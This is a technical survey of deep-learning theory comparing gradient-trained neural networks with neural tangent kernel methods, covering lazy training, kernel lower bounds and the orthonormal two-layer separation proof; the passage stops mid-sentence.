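# Training neural networks in polynomial time to beat the neural tangent kernel: the special cases proved so far

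## Background: wide networks, the neural tangent kernel and what it means to beat it

A neural network is trained by adjusting its weights to fit examples. Since 2018, much of the mathematical theory of training has rested on one simplification. If a network is very wide and its weights start at a suitable scale, training barely changes any single weight, and the network behaves like a linear predictor over features fixed by its random starting weights. Such a predictor is a kernel method, and its kernel is called the neural tangent kernel, or NTK.

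The simplification let theorists prove that gradient descent fits its training data, which had seemed too difficult for such a complicated optimisation problem. But a network equivalent to a kernel method predicts no better than that method, whereas networks in practice usually do better. Theorists have therefore looked for cases where they can prove that gradient-based training, in a reasonable computing time, learns something that kernels cannot learn as well. They have found only special cases, mostly two-layer networks on Gaussian data and three-layer networks that learn a function in stages.

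### Networks, training and cost

A two-layer network takes an input x, a vector of d numbers, and computes

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to m.

Each of the m hidden neurons takes the inner product of x with its own weight vector wᵢ and applies a fixed activation function σ, usually the ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0). The output layer adds up the results with weights aᵢ. The number of hidden neurons, m, is called the width. A three-layer network has a second hidden layer, which takes the outputs of the first layer in place of x.

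In most of the theorems, an unknown target network, or teacher, produces the labels, and a usually much wider learner, or student, trains on them. Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the learner's weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the average error on the training examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from one or a few random examples at each step. The population loss is the expected squared error on fresh inputs from the same distribution, and the sample complexity is the number of labelled examples a method needs to bring that loss below a given level. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of operations grows no faster than a fixed power of the dimension d and of the inverse of the acceptable error. Because training has to update every weight, a polynomial-time method can't use exponential width, or exponentially many steps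 or examples.

A kernel method begins with a feature map φ, chosen without looking at the labels, that turns an input x into a possibly infinite list of numbers φ(x). The predictor is linear in φ(x), so fitting its coefficients by minimizing squared error is a convex problem with no bad local minima. The method uses φ only through the kernel K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), and its predictor takes the form Σₙ cₙ K(x, xₙ), a weighted sum over the training inputs xₙ. Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, count any predictor of this form as a kernel method, however the coefficients are found. The output layer of a neural network is also linear in its hidden features, but training can use the labels to change those features.

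### Linearising a two-layer network

Take a two-layer network with a factor 1/√m in front, output weights aᵢ fixed at +1 or −1, and hidden weights that start at random values wᵢ⁰. Write wᵢ = wᵢ⁰ + uᵢ, so that uᵢ is the distance neuron i has moved. The first-order Taylor expansion around the start is

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢ σ′(wᵢ⁰·x) (uᵢ·x).

Here f₀ is the output before training, which one can set to zero by pairing identical neurons with opposite output signs. The remaining sum is a complicated function of x, but it is linear in the trainable quantities uᵢ. Its features are m blocks of d numbers, and block i is aᵢ σ′(wᵢ⁰·x) x/√m. For a ReLU the slope σ′ is either 0 or 1, so each block is a copy of the input (up to sign and scale) when x lies on the positive side of that neuron's starting hyperplane, and zero when x lies on the negative side. Training the linearised model changes the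 weights on these features, while the hyperplanes stay fixed at their random starting positions.

The inner product of these features for two inputs is the NTK of the network. As the width grows, the average over random neurons converges to a deterministic formula. For unit-length inputs and standard Gaussian starting weights, the formula is x·x′ (π − arccos(x·x′))/(2π). *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) uses this kernel. Training the output weights as well adds a second term. *Beyond Linearization in Deep Learning* (Lee, 2021) therefore treats the NTK as a family of kernels, whose mixture depends on the initialisation and on the learning rate of each layer.

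*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the NTK for networks of any depth and proved that, at infinite width, the kernel is deterministic at initialization and stays constant during training. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) showed that a sufficiently wide, fully trained ReLU network gives nearly the same prediction on any given input as kernel regression with the NTK.

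Some arithmetic shows why the approximation can hold. As Nichani, Bai and Lee (2022), in *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime*, point out, the network can fit its data with each neuron moving only about 1/√m, if one ignores the dependence on d. The linear term then adds m contributions of size 1/√m and multiplies by 1/√m, which comes to order one. The quadratic term adds m contributions of size 1/m and multiplies by the same factor, which leaves 1/√m, and that vanishes as the network widens. (A ReLU has no second derivative at its kink. There the corresponding fact is that so small a move flips a neuron's switch on only a small share of inputs.)

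### When training stays close to the linear model

Width does not produce this behaviour on its own. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named it lazy training and traced it to scale. Their criterion, for a model h with target output y and squared loss, is that the quantity

κ = ‖h − y‖ · ‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖²

is much smaller than one at the start, where Dh and D²h are the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. In words, the error can fall a long way before the features have time to change. If the initial output is zero, multiplying the model by a constant α divides κ by α, so almost any differentiable model becomes lazy once its output scale is large enough.

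For a two-layer network with a general factor α(m) in front, the same authors bound the average κ by roughly 1/√m + 1/(m·α(m)). As m grows, this bound goes to zero with the usual factor 1/√m but not with the smaller factor 1/m. With 1/m, the neurons have to move a substantial distance to produce any output, and the result is the "mean-field" limit, in which features change even at infinite width. The learning rate also matters, along with width and initial scale (*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, 2026).

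Chizat and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on labels from a three-neuron teacher, changing only the variance of the starting weights. In two dimensions, small starting weights turned towards the teacher's directions, while large ones hardly moved. Both runs still reached almost zero training loss. In 100 dimensions, the error on new inputs grew with the initial variance until it levelled off at the linearised model's error.

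Researchers disagree somewhat about what counts as feature learning. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, say everyone agrees that it requires at least that the hidden activations on a given input change from their starting values. In the NTK limit they do not change. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues instead that one can define meaningful features in the lazy regime and that these do evolve. This view has some support, since Jacot and colleagues had already noted that the change in each activation shrinks with width while the collective change remains significant. The dispute matters little for a comparison with kernels, because however one describes the hidden layers, the network's predictor in this limit is linear in a feature map that does not depend on the labels. Any limitation of such predictors therefore applies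 to it.

### What an NTK guarantee gives

The standard guarantee comes from Arora and colleagues. Let y be the vector of n training labels and H the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs. For a wide enough two-layer ReLU network that gradient descent has trained to fit the data, the expected error on new inputs is, with high probability, at most about

√(2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n)

plus a term that shrinks like √(log n / n). (Their theorem is for losses between 0 and 1 that change no faster than the prediction does.) The proof shows that the weights as a whole move at most about √(yᵀH⁻¹y), and that networks so close to their starting point form too small a class to overfit badly. The width has to exceed a high polynomial in n, but it does not appear in the bound, and anyone can compute the bound before training. On two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR, two standard image collections, it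 separated true labels from random ones and followed the test error as the authors mixed the two. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends this kind of bound to deeper networks with all layers trained by SGD.

The same theory shows how many examples the guarantee requires. For labels of the form (β·x)ᵖ, with p equal to one or even, Arora and colleagues prove that √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most 3p‖β‖ᵖ. Their inputs have length one, so β·x is typically about ‖β‖/√d, and β needs length about √d for the labels to be of order one. The bound therefore requires roughly dᵖ examples. A better proof would not remove this requirement for kernels that depend only on the inner product of their inputs. According to Salesforce's *When are Neural Networks more powerful than Neural Tangent Kernels?*, a summary by researchers in the area, dᵖ is also a lower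 bound for learning degree-p polynomials on the sphere with any such kernel.

But (β·x)ᵖ depends on a single direction, so a learner that found β would face a one-dimensional problem. The NTK cannot exploit this because H does not depend on the labels, and a bound built on H cannot account for features the network learns during training. The more recent bound in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) uses a kernel that changes along the training path, and it recovers the NTK regime as a special case. However, evaluating such a bound requires knowing the path, and the main difficulty is predicting where the path leads.

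### The two halves of a separation result

Proving that trained networks beat kernels requires two theorems about the same set of target functions. The first shows that a specified training algorithm, starting from a random initialization, reaches a small population loss with polynomial width and polynomially many examples and steps. The second shows that no kernel method with comparable resources reaches a loss that low.

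Li, Ma and Zhang (2020), in *Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK*, prove a gap in loss when the target is a two-layer network with orthonormal weights and the inputs are Gaussian. A modified gradient descent reaches a loss of order 1/d^(1+Q) for a small positive constant Q, while every kernel method with polynomially many features or examples has a loss of at least order 1/d. Other results instead compare how many examples the network and the kernel method need to reach the same loss.

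The kernel theorem has to cover a class of targets, because for any single target f\* known in advance, the kernel f\*(x)·f\*(x′) has one feature and fits perfectly. So the kernel is fixed first, and the theorem then shows that it fails on some target in the class. A theorem for all kernels is also more useful than a bound for one NTK, which leaves open the possibility that another initialisation, or a kernel of a quite different design, would do better.

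The training theorem is usually the harder half. Proving only that a good network exists is weaker, because it leaves open whether training can find that network. For a kernel method, an existence proof is nearly enough, since the fitting problem is convex and an algorithm can find the best predictor. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty for networks. In its data, the label depends on two coordinates and is +1 at the points (±1, 0) and −1 at (0, ±1), while the other d − 2 coordinates are coin flips. Four ReLU neurons are enough to separate the classes. The network that minimises the loss plus a small penalty on the squared weights learns the task from about d examples, whereas the NTK needs about d². But the proof that a noisy form of gradient descent reaches this minimiser in polynomially many iterations covers only networks of infinite width,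 which no one can run.

In practice, too, training can fail to find a network with small weights even when one exists. Allen-Zhu and Li took a degree-6 polynomial in 6 of the input's d coordinates. They could build a two-layer network with small weights for it by hand, and if training found a network with weights that small, about d examples would be enough to learn the function. With d = 40 and 5,000 examples, SGD from a random start never found one, even though they searched exhaustively over widths, learning rates and weight penalties.

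Lee describes the resulting gap as lying between two classes of functions. The first contains the functions that kernels learn efficiently, but kernels take no advantage of targets that depend on only a few directions. The second contains every small teacher network and can in principle be learned from few examples, but known hardness results make it very unlikely that any efficient algorithm learns all of it. The targets in a separation theorem have to lie somewhere between the two classes.

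### The Hermite expansion

When the data is Gaussian, expanding a target function in Hermite polynomials is a standard way to see which part of it is hard to learn. There is one Hermite polynomial for each degree, starting with h₀ = 1, h₁ = x and h₂ = (x² − 1)/√2. For a standard Gaussian variable x, they are uncorrelated with one another and have mean square one. Any function g with a finite mean square is a sum Σₖ ĝₖhₖ(x), where the coefficient ĝₖ is the average of g(x)hₖ(x). The squared coefficients add up to the mean square of g, so ĝₖ² is the part of the mean square that comes from degree k.

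The activation in the targets of Li and colleagues is g(x) = |x|, whose mean square is 1. The degree-0 coefficient is the average of |x|, which is √(2/π), and its square is 2/π, or about 0.637. The degree-2 coefficient is the average of |x|(x² − 1)/√2, which is 1/√π, and its square is 1/π, or about 0.318. The odd-degree coefficients are zero because |x| is symmetric. Degrees 4 and above together contribute the remaining 1 − 3/π, or about 0.045, more than half of it from degree 4. So a parabola captures |x| except for a small remainder that comes from the kink.

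That remainder is small, but so is the variance of the label. Consider the target f\*(x) = (1/d) Σᵢ |wᵢ\*·x| with d orthonormal directions wᵢ\*. The projections wᵢ\*·x are independent standard Gaussians, so the variances of the d terms add. The label's variance is (1 − 2/π)/d, or about 0.36/d, and the part from degree 4 upwards contributes about 0.045/d, roughly an eighth of the total. A loss of order 1/d is therefore a fixed fraction of the label's variance.

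The higher degrees also contain all the information about the teacher's directions. With equal output weights, the degree-2 part of this target depends only on Σᵢ (wᵢ\*·x)², which equals the squared length of x for any orthonormal directions, so fitting degrees 0 and 2 exactly gives no information about the teacher's weights.

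## Lower bounds: what methods with fixed features cannot learn

A short proof shows that if the class of possible targets is large enough, any features fixed before seeing the labels can express only a small part of it.

### The counting argument

Suppose the target is one of M functions g₁, …, g_M that are orthonormal, meaning that each has mean square one and the average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) is zero whenever i and j differ. A method with fixed features can use any N features, chosen without looking at the labels. With no limit on data or computing time, it then fits each target with the linear combination of those features that comes closest to it.

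All these combinations lie in a space of dimension at most N. Pick orthonormal functions u₁, …, u_N that span it (fewer if some features are redundant), and write ⟨u, g⟩ for the average of u(x)g(x). The best approximation to gⱼ is its projection onto the space, and the squared error left over is

1 − Σᵢ ⟨uᵢ, gⱼ⟩².

We now sum the captured parts Σᵢ ⟨uᵢ, gⱼ⟩² over all M targets. Because the targets are orthonormal, Bessel's inequality says that for each uᵢ, the sum of ⟨uᵢ, gⱼ⟩² over j is at most the mean square of uᵢ, which is one. The N functions therefore capture at most N of the targets' total squared norm, which is M, so the squared error averaged over the targets is at least 1 − N/M.

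As an example, suppose the input is 100 independent random signs, each +1 or −1, and the target is the product of some 4 of them. Two different products are orthogonal, because multiplying them leaves at least one unpaired sign, whose average is zero. There are 100·99·98·97/24 = 3,921,225 such products. With 100,000 features, at least 97% of the squared error remains on average over these targets. At most 200,000 targets, about 5%, can have a squared error below one half.

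The argument tolerates some slack. *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025) gives a version in which the features may be random and the targets may be slightly correlated. To reach an average error of ε, the expected dimension must be at least

M(1 − ε) / (1 + √(Σ ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩²)),

where the sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j. When the correlations vanish, this is the same bound as before.

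*On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (2021) explains how symmetry can be used to identify a specific hard target, which an average over targets alone cannot do. Suppose the features in the example are random and their distribution stays the same when the 100 coordinates are permuted, as is usually true of random starting weights. Then the expected error is the same for every product of four signs, so it is at least 97% for each of them, including x₁x₂x₃x₄.

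The argument depends on squaring the error. *Low-dimensional approximation of uniformly bounded orthonormal systems* (Malykhin, 2026) proves a weaker bound for average absolute error. It shows that approximating M orthonormal, uniformly bounded functions well, such as products of signs, requires a dimension of at least order √M. Part of this weakening is unavoidable, because for the full set of M = 2^d products of d signs, a space of dimension M^(1−a), for some small positive a, brings the average absolute error of every product down to nearly M^(−1/2). Such an approximation must be close on most inputs and far off on a few, and squaring gives those few large errors much more weight.

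### From features to training examples

The same count limits what a kernel method can learn from N examples. Its predictor is Σₙ cₙK(x, xₙ), where the labels affect only the coefficients cₙ. For a given kernel, the predictor therefore lies in a space of dimension at most N that depends only on the training inputs, even if the kernel has infinitely many features. The average error over the targets is again at least 1 − N/M, whatever loss or penalty one uses to find the coefficients. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) uses this argument to derive sample lower bounds for linear methods in general.

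In the example, a kernel method needs nearly two million examples to halve the error. Far fewer are usually enough to identify the right product. A wrong product agrees with each label with probability one half, so after 30 examples the expected number of wrong products that still fit all the labels is below 0.004. But finding the right one by brute force means testing nearly four million candidates. The counting argument applies only to kernel methods and leaves open whether gradient descent on a network could do better here, which a separation result would also have to prove.

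If only part of a target is hard for kernels, the lower bound applies only to that part. So in the theorem of Li and colleagues, the unavoidable kernel loss is of order 1/d, and Allen-Zhu and Li prove a kernel bound of α², where α is the small weight on the harder part of their target. For classification, the corresponding measure of a function class is its dimension complexity, the smallest number of fixed features over which every function in the class is a linear classifier.

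### Polynomials on isotropic data

Much sharper results exist for kernels that depend only on the inner product x·x′. These kernels include the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth with independent Gaussian starting weights. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) studies inputs that are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions. Such data are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in every direction.

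If the number of examples lies between d^k and d^(k+1), and is not too close to either, no kernel of this kind has a lower error than the best polynomial of degree k. Kernel ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the predictor, reaches that error under mild conditions on the kernel. It then learns the part of the target up to degree k and misses the higher-degree part. As the number of examples grows, the error falls in steps near d, d², d³ and so on.

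The powers of d come from the same count, since there are about d^k/k! independent polynomials of degree k and a kernel that depends only on inner products has to weight them all equally. Because of this symmetry, the theorem holds for each target separately. For example, the function x₁³ − 3x₁ depends on only one coordinate, but with appreciably fewer than d³ examples (a million when d = 100), no such kernel does better on it than always predicting zero.

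A finite number of random neurons limits the degree a model can fit, much as a finite number of examples does. If training changes only the output weights, a model with between d^k and d^(k+1) random neurons fits the target only up to degree k. The linearised model in which the hidden weights move has d parameters per neuron, so it fits one degree higher with the same number of neurons. Ghorbani and colleagues also checked this at moderate dimensions. Random features did no better than a constant on a simple quadratic function with inputs of 20 to 100 dimensions, and neither did the linearised network on a cubic in 30 and 50 dimensions.

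A lower bound for kernels completes a separation between kernel methods and gradient descent on the simplest possible teacher, a single neuron σ(w\*·x) with a weight vector of length one. Earlier work had proved that, under technical conditions on σ, gradient descent on one neuron learns this target from about d log d examples, where d is the input dimension. If σ is not a polynomial, a kernel's error stays above a positive constant when the number of examples is any fixed power of d.

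That constant can be small, however. For a ReLU, it follows from the Hermite coefficients of |x|, because max(x, 0) = (x + |x|)/2. The part above degree 2 has mean square (1 − 3/π)/4, or about 0.011, while the variance of the label is about 0.34. A suitable kernel can therefore reduce the error to about 3% of the label's variance with somewhat more than d² examples. The error then stays near that level until about d⁴ examples, since the degree-3 coefficient is zero. The gap in sample complexity is therefore large only when the target error is below about 3% of the variance.

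### Structured inputs

Most real data are far from isotropic. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, study inputs that vary more strongly in the directions that matter. The target depends on d₀ of the d dimensions. The inputs have variance r² in each of those dimensions and variance 1 in each of the others. The staircase survives, but its steps come at powers of an effective dimension,

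max(d₀, d/r²),

in place of d.

In one of the paper's simulations, d is 1,024 and d₀ is 16. With r = 1, the effective dimension is 1,024, and a kernel needs on the order of 10¹² examples to learn a polynomial of degree 4. With r = 8, the effective dimension is 16, and the kernel needs about 65,000. When r is 8 or more, the kernel does about as well as if it had been given the relevant directions in advance. By contrast, the error that a network of a given width can achieve has an upper bound that does not depend on r. In the simulations, trained networks did get worse as r shrank, but much less than the kernels did.

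This may help explain why kernels do well on some image datasets. In Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, coarse patterns account for most of the variation between images and probably contain most of the information about the label. Ghorbani and colleagues found that kernels and two-layer networks had similar accuracy on the original images. When they added noise to the fine detail, which makes the inputs more isotropic, the kernels lost accuracy much faster than the network. The theorems for isotropic inputs therefore overstate the disadvantage of kernels when inputs vary most in the informative directions.

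### An exponential bound for one neuron

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, prove a lower bound that is exponential in d, again for a single neuron. The inputs are Gaussian and the target is max(w\*·x + b\*, 0), where w\* has length d³ and b\* is some number of size at most 6d⁴ + 1. Suppose a combination of R random features, with coefficients cᵢ, has a squared error of at most 1/50. Then, with high probability,

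R · maxᵢ |cᵢ| ≥ exp(γd) / (200d⁴)

for a positive constant γ. Either the number of features or the size of the coefficients has to be exponential.

The proof adds up about 6d² ReLUs with the same weight vector and different offsets to form a zigzag wave along one direction. If the direction is random, the wave has an exponentially small correlation with any fixed function, including each feature, so approximating it well takes exponentially many features or exponentially large coefficients. The same is true of at least one of the ReLUs, because adding up good approximations of all of them would give a good approximation of the wave.

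For any fixed choice of features, including the functions K(·, xₙ) of a kernel method, the theorem guarantees only that some w\* is hard. If the features begin with a random linear map of the input, as the neurons of a randomly initialised network do, then by symmetry every w\* of the given length is hard.

The exponential bound is compatible with the staircase, where polynomially many examples bring the error on a ReLU down to 3%, because the two results concern very different levels of accuracy. Since the output of a ReLU scales with its weights and offset, a squared error of 1/50 on a neuron of length d³ is equivalent to one of 1/(50d⁶) on a neuron of length one. Fixed features can learn a rough version of the neuron with polynomial resources, but the extra precision requires exponentially more. The bound also does not rule out using a modest number of features with huge coefficients.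 Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that one can remove this loophole.

### A regularised network against the NTK

Wei and colleagues prove their gap of d against d² examples for a classification task with two informative coordinates. They show that with up to about d² examples, every kernel predictor Σₙ βₙK(x, xₙ) misclassifies a constant fraction of new inputs, whatever the coefficients βₙ and the relative scale of the two layers at initialisation. They explain that the NTK spreads its weight over infinitely many random features. A predictor that concentrated on the few informative ones would need a very large norm, so the kernel fits the training labels mostly through features unrelated to the label.

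This bound is specific to the NTK. In the data used to prove it, the label equals x₁² − x₂² and every other coordinate has xᵢ² = 1, so a kernel with the d features x₁², …, x_d² would learn the task from a few examples.

For the network, the theorem concerns the exact global minimum of the logistic loss plus λ times the sum of squared weights, where λ must be smaller than some inverse power of the number of examples n. As λ shrinks, the minimiser's margin approaches the largest possible value. The margin is the smallest value of label times output on the training set, after scaling the full weight vector to length one. Four neurons are enough for a constant margin and the inputs have length about √d, so a standard bound gives an error of order √(d/n).

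The theorem simply assumes that one has this minimiser, and gives no procedure for finding it at finite width. Their noisy gradient descent for infinite width is a continuous flow that moves a whole distribution of neurons downhill while constantly reinitialising a small fraction of them at random. The polynomial bound on its running time requires a solution of the flow equations to exist, and it requires the neurons to be differentiable in their weights, which ReLU neurons are not. (A version with discrete steps avoids the first assumption but needs more smoothness.)

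The fraction of reinitialised neurons is also exponentially small in d. A finite network would need exponentially many neurons for that fraction to amount to even one neuron, so it isn't obvious how to extend the proof to networks of polynomial width.

Their simulation is consistent with the idea that the penalty helps. They trained a two-layer network with large starting weights on 200 examples in 20 dimensions, labeled by a ten-neuron teacher. Without a penalty, few hidden neurons switched on or off for any training input, as expected in lazy training. Many more switched with a penalty, and test accuracy improved.

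### Kernels refitted to the labels

All of these bounds assume that the features are chosen without using the labels. The counting argument therefore doesn't cover a method that fits a kernel predictor, uses it to design a better kernel, and fits again. Each fit is an ordinary kernel regression, but the second kernel depends on the target, so the predictors for different targets need not lie in a single N-dimensional space.

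The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is one way to design the better kernel. It applies to multi-index models, which are targets that depend on the input only through a few unknown directions. The gradient v of such a target lies in the span of those directions. The AGOP is the average of the d × d matrix vvᵀ over the inputs. For example, the target x₁x₂ on random signs has gradient (x₂, x₁, 0, …, 0). Its AGOP has ones in the first two diagonal entries and zeros everywhere else, so it identifies the two coordinates the target depends on.

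The true gradients are unknown, so a method called the recursive feature machine estimates them from a fitted predictor. It uses a kernel of the form g(xᵀMx′/d), where g is a fixed function and M is a d × d matrix that starts as the identity. It then repeats three steps:

1. Fit kernel ridge regression to the labelled examples with the current M.
2. Compute the gradient of the fitted predictor at every training input, and average the outer products.
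3. Add a small multiple η of the identity, so that no direction disappears entirely, and rescale the result to get the new M.

Changing M amounts to stretching the inputs along some directions before applying the original kernel. If the AGOP is accurate, the stretched inputs look like the structured data on which kernels do well.

*Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proves that the first fit can reveal the relevant directions even while its predictions are poor. The inputs are vectors of random signs, and the target is a polynomial of fixed degree in a fixed number r of directions. With d^(p+δ) examples, where δ is between 0 and 1, the first fit captures only the part of the target up to degree p, as the staircase predicts. But if that part varies in all r relevant directions, the r leading eigenvectors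 of the AGOP span nearly the same space as those directions. The theorem also requires mild smoothness conditions on the kernel and relevant directions that are not too concentrated on any single coordinate.

One of their test targets, z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24, where z = u·x for an unknown direction u, shows how many examples this can save. With somewhat more than d examples, kernel regression learns the linear term and misses roughly half of the variance, but the gradients of the fitted function identify u. Once u is known, learning the rest is a one-dimensional problem, whereas a fixed kernel would need about d⁴ examples to learn it.

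It is unclear whether trained networks can find the relevant directions with fewer examples than the AGOP theorem requires. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) proves that a two-layer network learns a polynomial from a number of examples that grows like d², when the quadratic part of the target reveals all the relevant directions. In that situation, the AGOP theorem needs only slightly more than d² examples to find them, although it applies to random-sign inputs and the 2022 result to Gaussian inputs. A proof that a network beats "every kernel method" therefore shows an advantage over methods with features fixed in advance, and a refitted kernel might share that advantage.

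Zhu and colleagues show that the first update stretches the relevant directions relative to the others, by a factor that grows with d, but they have not proved that the second fit predicts better. By analogy with the structured-input results, they conjecture that the effective dimension falls to d√η after the update. Their choice of η is never much smaller than d^(−1/4), so a single update would lower the effective dimension only to about d^(7/8). Repeated updates may lower it further. In their simulations with d = 100, five iterations substantially reduced both the test error and the error in the estimated directions.

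The method also does not enable kernels to learn every target in the counting argument. For a product of four signs, the relevant directions first appear at degree 4. With appreciably fewer than d⁴ examples, the first fit is close to zero everywhere, and the theorem does not guarantee that the gradients of that fit are useful.

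## Two-layer networks with orthonormal weights on Gaussian data

Li and colleagues prove both a training guarantee for neural networks and a lower bound for kernel methods on one family of two-layer targets, which together separate the two approaches. The training guarantee is for a slightly modified gradient descent on the ordinary squared loss that starts from random weights and updates all the hidden neurons at once. The lower bound applies even to kernels designed with knowledge of the family.

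### The target and the training algorithm

The input x is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian variables, and the label is exactly

f\*(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ |wⱼ\*·x|, with j running from 1 to d.

The d directions wⱼ\* are orthonormal, so they form a complete set of perpendicular axes. The weights aⱼ add up to 1, and each lies between 1/(κd) and κ/d for a constant κ. Since |z| = max(z, 0) + max(−z, 0), the target is also a ReLU network with 2d neurons.

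The learner is a ReLU network with m neurons, where m is much larger than 2d:

f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖ max(wᵢ·x, 0).

Each neuron's output weight equals the length of its weight vector. If output weights are positive, this doesn't limit the functions the network can represent, because rescaling w turns any neuron a·max(w·x, 0) into one of this form. It leaves only one set of weights to track and makes each neuron's gradient proportional to the length of its weight vector, so that length grows or shrinks by a percentage at each step. The factor 1/m, in place of the 1/√m used for the NTK, keeps the network out of the lazy regime.

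The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw every wᵢ from a Gaussian with variance 1/d in each coordinate, which gives it a length close to 1.
2. In stage 1, take about d²/(η log d) gradient steps on the training loss, where η is the learning rate. Stop updating any neuron whose squared length exceeds a cap 1/λ₀.
3. In stage 2, raise the cap to 1/λ₁ and take about d^(1+10Q)/η further steps.

Li and colleagues call the cap "truncation." Both λ₀ and λ₁ are inverse polynomials in d, and λ₁ is much smaller than λ₀. The length of stage 1 also includes a constant that depends on κ.

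With polynomially many neurons, examples and steps, the final population loss is at most of order 1/d^(1+Q) for some constant Q between 0 and 1/100, except with probability inverse polynomial in d.

### The loss as a sum of tensor problems

The proof begins with a formula from Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*. Take two vectors u and v of length one. Then u·x and v·x are standard Gaussian variables with correlation u·v, and the average of hⱼ(u·x)hₖ(v·x) is (u·v)ᵏ if j = k and zero otherwise. This follows from the identity

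exp(tz − t²/2) = Σₖ hₖ(z) tᵏ/√(k!).

The average of exp(s u·x − s²/2) times exp(t v·x − t²/2) is exp(st u·v), whose power series contains only terms with equal powers of s and t. Comparing the coefficients of sʲtᵏ on both sides gives the result.

The power (u·v)ᵏ is an inner product of two tensors. Let u^⊗k be the tensor of order k, an array of dᵏ numbers containing every product of k coordinates of u. For k = 2, it is the matrix uuᵀ. Multiplying u^⊗k and v^⊗k entry by entry and summing the results gives (u·v)ᵏ. So to compute a squared loss, one can replace the neuron |u·x| with the list of tensors ĝₖu^⊗k, where ĝₖ is the degree-k Hermite coefficient of |z|.

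Suppose for now that the learner also has absolute-value neurons, and write ŵ for w/‖w‖. Its population loss is then

L = Σₖ ĝₖ² ‖ (1/m) Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖² ŵᵢ^⊗k − Σⱼ aⱼ wⱼ\*^⊗k ‖²,

where k runs over the even numbers and the squared norm is the sum of squared entries. The first coefficients ĝₖ² are 2/π, 1/π and 1/(12π).

If the learner uses ReLU instead of the absolute value, the even part of each neuron is half as large, because max(z, 0) = (z + |z|)/2, so the squared lengths have to average 2 instead of 1. The linear part also adds a term of order 1, proportional to the squared length of (1/m) Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖wᵢ. A symmetry argument removes this term, and the factor of two affects only constants, so the formulas below keep the absolute-value form.

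Each term in the sum is a tensor decomposition problem, where the goal is to find vectors whose tensor powers add up to a given tensor. Order 0 requires only that the average of ‖w‖² over the neurons equal 1. Order 2 requires the average of wwᵀ to equal Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ\*wⱼ\*ᵀ. When every aⱼ is 1/d, this matrix is the identity divided by d, and neurons spread evenly over all directions fit it perfectly.

Order 4 does identify the directions. In rotated coordinates where wⱼ\* is the j-th axis, the entries of the target's order-4 tensor whose four indices are all equal sum to Σⱼ aⱼ = 1. For the learner, the same sum is the average of ‖w‖² Σⱼ ŵⱼ⁴. Since ŵ has length one, Σⱼ ŵⱼ⁴ is at most 1, with equality only if ŵ points along an axis. A learner that fits orders 0 and 4 exactly must therefore have every nonzero neuron on one of the true directions, up to sign.

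Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied the tensor problem on its own in *Beyond Lazy Training for Over-parameterized Tensor Decomposition*. In a lazy regime, fitting a tensor of order l takes at least about d^(l−1) components, or d³ for order 4. If the tensor is a sum of r terms with r much smaller than d, a variant of gradient descent needs only about r^(2.5l) log d components. This bound is no better than the lazy one when r = d, as in the target here, so Li and colleagues needed an argument that uses orthogonality.

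### A symmetry that separates the coordinates

Li and colleagues first analyse a network with infinitely many neurons, described by a probability distribution over weight vectors. They rotate the coordinates so that the true directions become the axes. The rotation changes neither the input distribution nor the distribution of starting weights.

Flipping the sign of any single coordinate leaves the starting distribution unchanged. Gradient descent preserves this symmetry because coordinate j of a neuron's gradient contains only odd powers of the neuron's own j-th coordinate. Two neurons that start as mirror images therefore remain mirror images.

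As a result, any average over the neurons that contains an odd power of some coordinate is zero. The order-1 term of a ReLU learner vanishes, and the average of wwᵀ is diagonal. For a neuron v, orders 0 and 2 then contribute

dvᵢ/dt = −[b₀(E‖w‖² − 1) + b₂(E wᵢ² − aᵢ)] vᵢ,

where E is the average over all neurons, t is the number of steps times η, and b₀ and b₂ are positive constants. Without the symmetry, every coordinate of v would affect every other. With it, coordinate i depends on the rest of the network only through the total squared length and the second moment in direction i.

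### Fitting orders 0 and 2, and then a plateau

At initialization, the squared coordinates of a typical neuron are about 1/d. Ignoring logarithms, orders 0 and 2 contribute about d^(−1.5) to each coordinate of its gradient, while orders 4 and above contribute about d^(−2.5). Training therefore behaves as if only orders 0 and 2 existed for roughly the first (d log d)/η steps. It multiplies the i-th coordinate of nearly all neurons by the same factor until E wᵢ² is close to aᵢ, so the relative sizes of the neurons in that coordinate barely change from their random initialization.

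Once the error in orders 0 and 2 is down to about (log d)/d² per coordinate, order 4 takes over. A coordinate of a neuron then grows approximately as

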